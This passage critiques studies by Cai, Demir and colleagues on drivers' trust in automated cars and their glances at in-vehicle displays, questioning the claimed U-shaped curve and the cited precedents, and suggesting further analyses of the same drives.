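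The tablet results are reasonable grounds for a second study, but they are too fragile to establish a U and offer even less support for a steady, accelerating rise.

### The earlier studies cited as precedent

Cai and colleagues say their non-linear results are consistent with three earlier papers. Two, by Tenhundfeld and colleagues, concern a Tesla's automatic parking and ways to measure trust outside the laboratory. The third did fit a squared trust term, but the outcome it modeled was not attention.

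*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiment, in which 22 teams flew a simulated drone. Each team had a human navigator, a human photographer and a pilot the other two believed was an AI. The pilot was actually an experimenter following a script in another room. In most missions, the pilot gave the team false information or took a wrong action, and the other two had to notice and correct the error.

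The linear and squared trust terms together explained 12% of the variation in how often teams recovered from the pilot's failures. Teams recovered more often when trust was moderate. If they did so because they paid closer attention, this would be indirect evidence for an inverted U, not for an accelerating shift towards a display. But recovery also depended on persistent communication with the pilot, and the experiment did not record where people looked.

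The statistical evidence is modest too. Demir and colleagues treated 84 sets of answers as independent, although they came from 44 people who mostly answered twice and shared a recovery score with a teammate. The overall p-value was just below 0.05, and accounting for the repeated answers could easily raise it above that.

The paper also contains a U-shaped curve, but with trust as the outcome. Trust in the pilot was lowest when the team's communication pattern was moderately predictable. Neither curve is a precedent for the tablet results, because a squared term in one relationship is not evidence for the shape of another.

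The group's earlier paper, *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2025), is closer in subject. It reports that trust was associated with longer and more frequent looks at in-vehicle displays and a shorter delay before the first look. It stresses the "nonlinearity" of the effect and suggests that "overly high trust" may reduce attention to displays that matter for monitoring. That paper also had 34 participants, four modes and the same three measures, so it is probably an earlier report of the same drives and should not count as a replication.

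"Overly high" is also more than these data can establish, because nobody compared the ratings with what the car could do.

### Further analyses of the same drives

The most useful addition would be a plot of each driver's trust rating against their time on the tablet. It would show how many drivers determine the left side of each curve and whether tablet time stays flat before it rises. The two-lines test could then check for a real change of direction, and repeating the regressions with each driver left out in turn would show whether the bend depends on one person.

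The recordings could also help explain why drivers looked at the tablet. The researchers originally marked four areas on the tablet and separated the road from the landscape. Analysing these areas separately might distinguish looks at the perception rating from searches for the button. The researchers could also separate looks that followed a message or sound from looks during quiet stretches of automated driving, when drivers chose whether to check. Frequent short glances in those stretches would suggest supervision, while long ones during heavy traffic would be more worrying.

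Age could also produce some of the U if older drivers gave unusually low or high ratings and took longer to read the tablet. Eligible participants were aged 18 to 85, and the standard deviation of the sample's ages was 16 years. The researchers also asked about driving experience, so they could add age and experience to the regressions, though a sample of 34 would not support many more variables.

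Cai and colleagues also fitted mixed models, which account for repeated events for each driver and for differences between drivers. Those models include area, mode and time but not trust. By adding trust and its square, researchers could test in one analysis whether the curve for the tablet differs from the curve for the road, instead of running dozens of separate regressions. The sample of trust ratings would still be small.

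Participants discussed their trust in interviews after the drive. If the wary drivers said they had looked at the tablet to see what the car had detected, the left side of the U would be much easier to interpret as monitoring. Their response times to takeover requests would also help, since drivers who used the tablet to supervise the car should have been better prepared to respond than drivers who were distracted by it.
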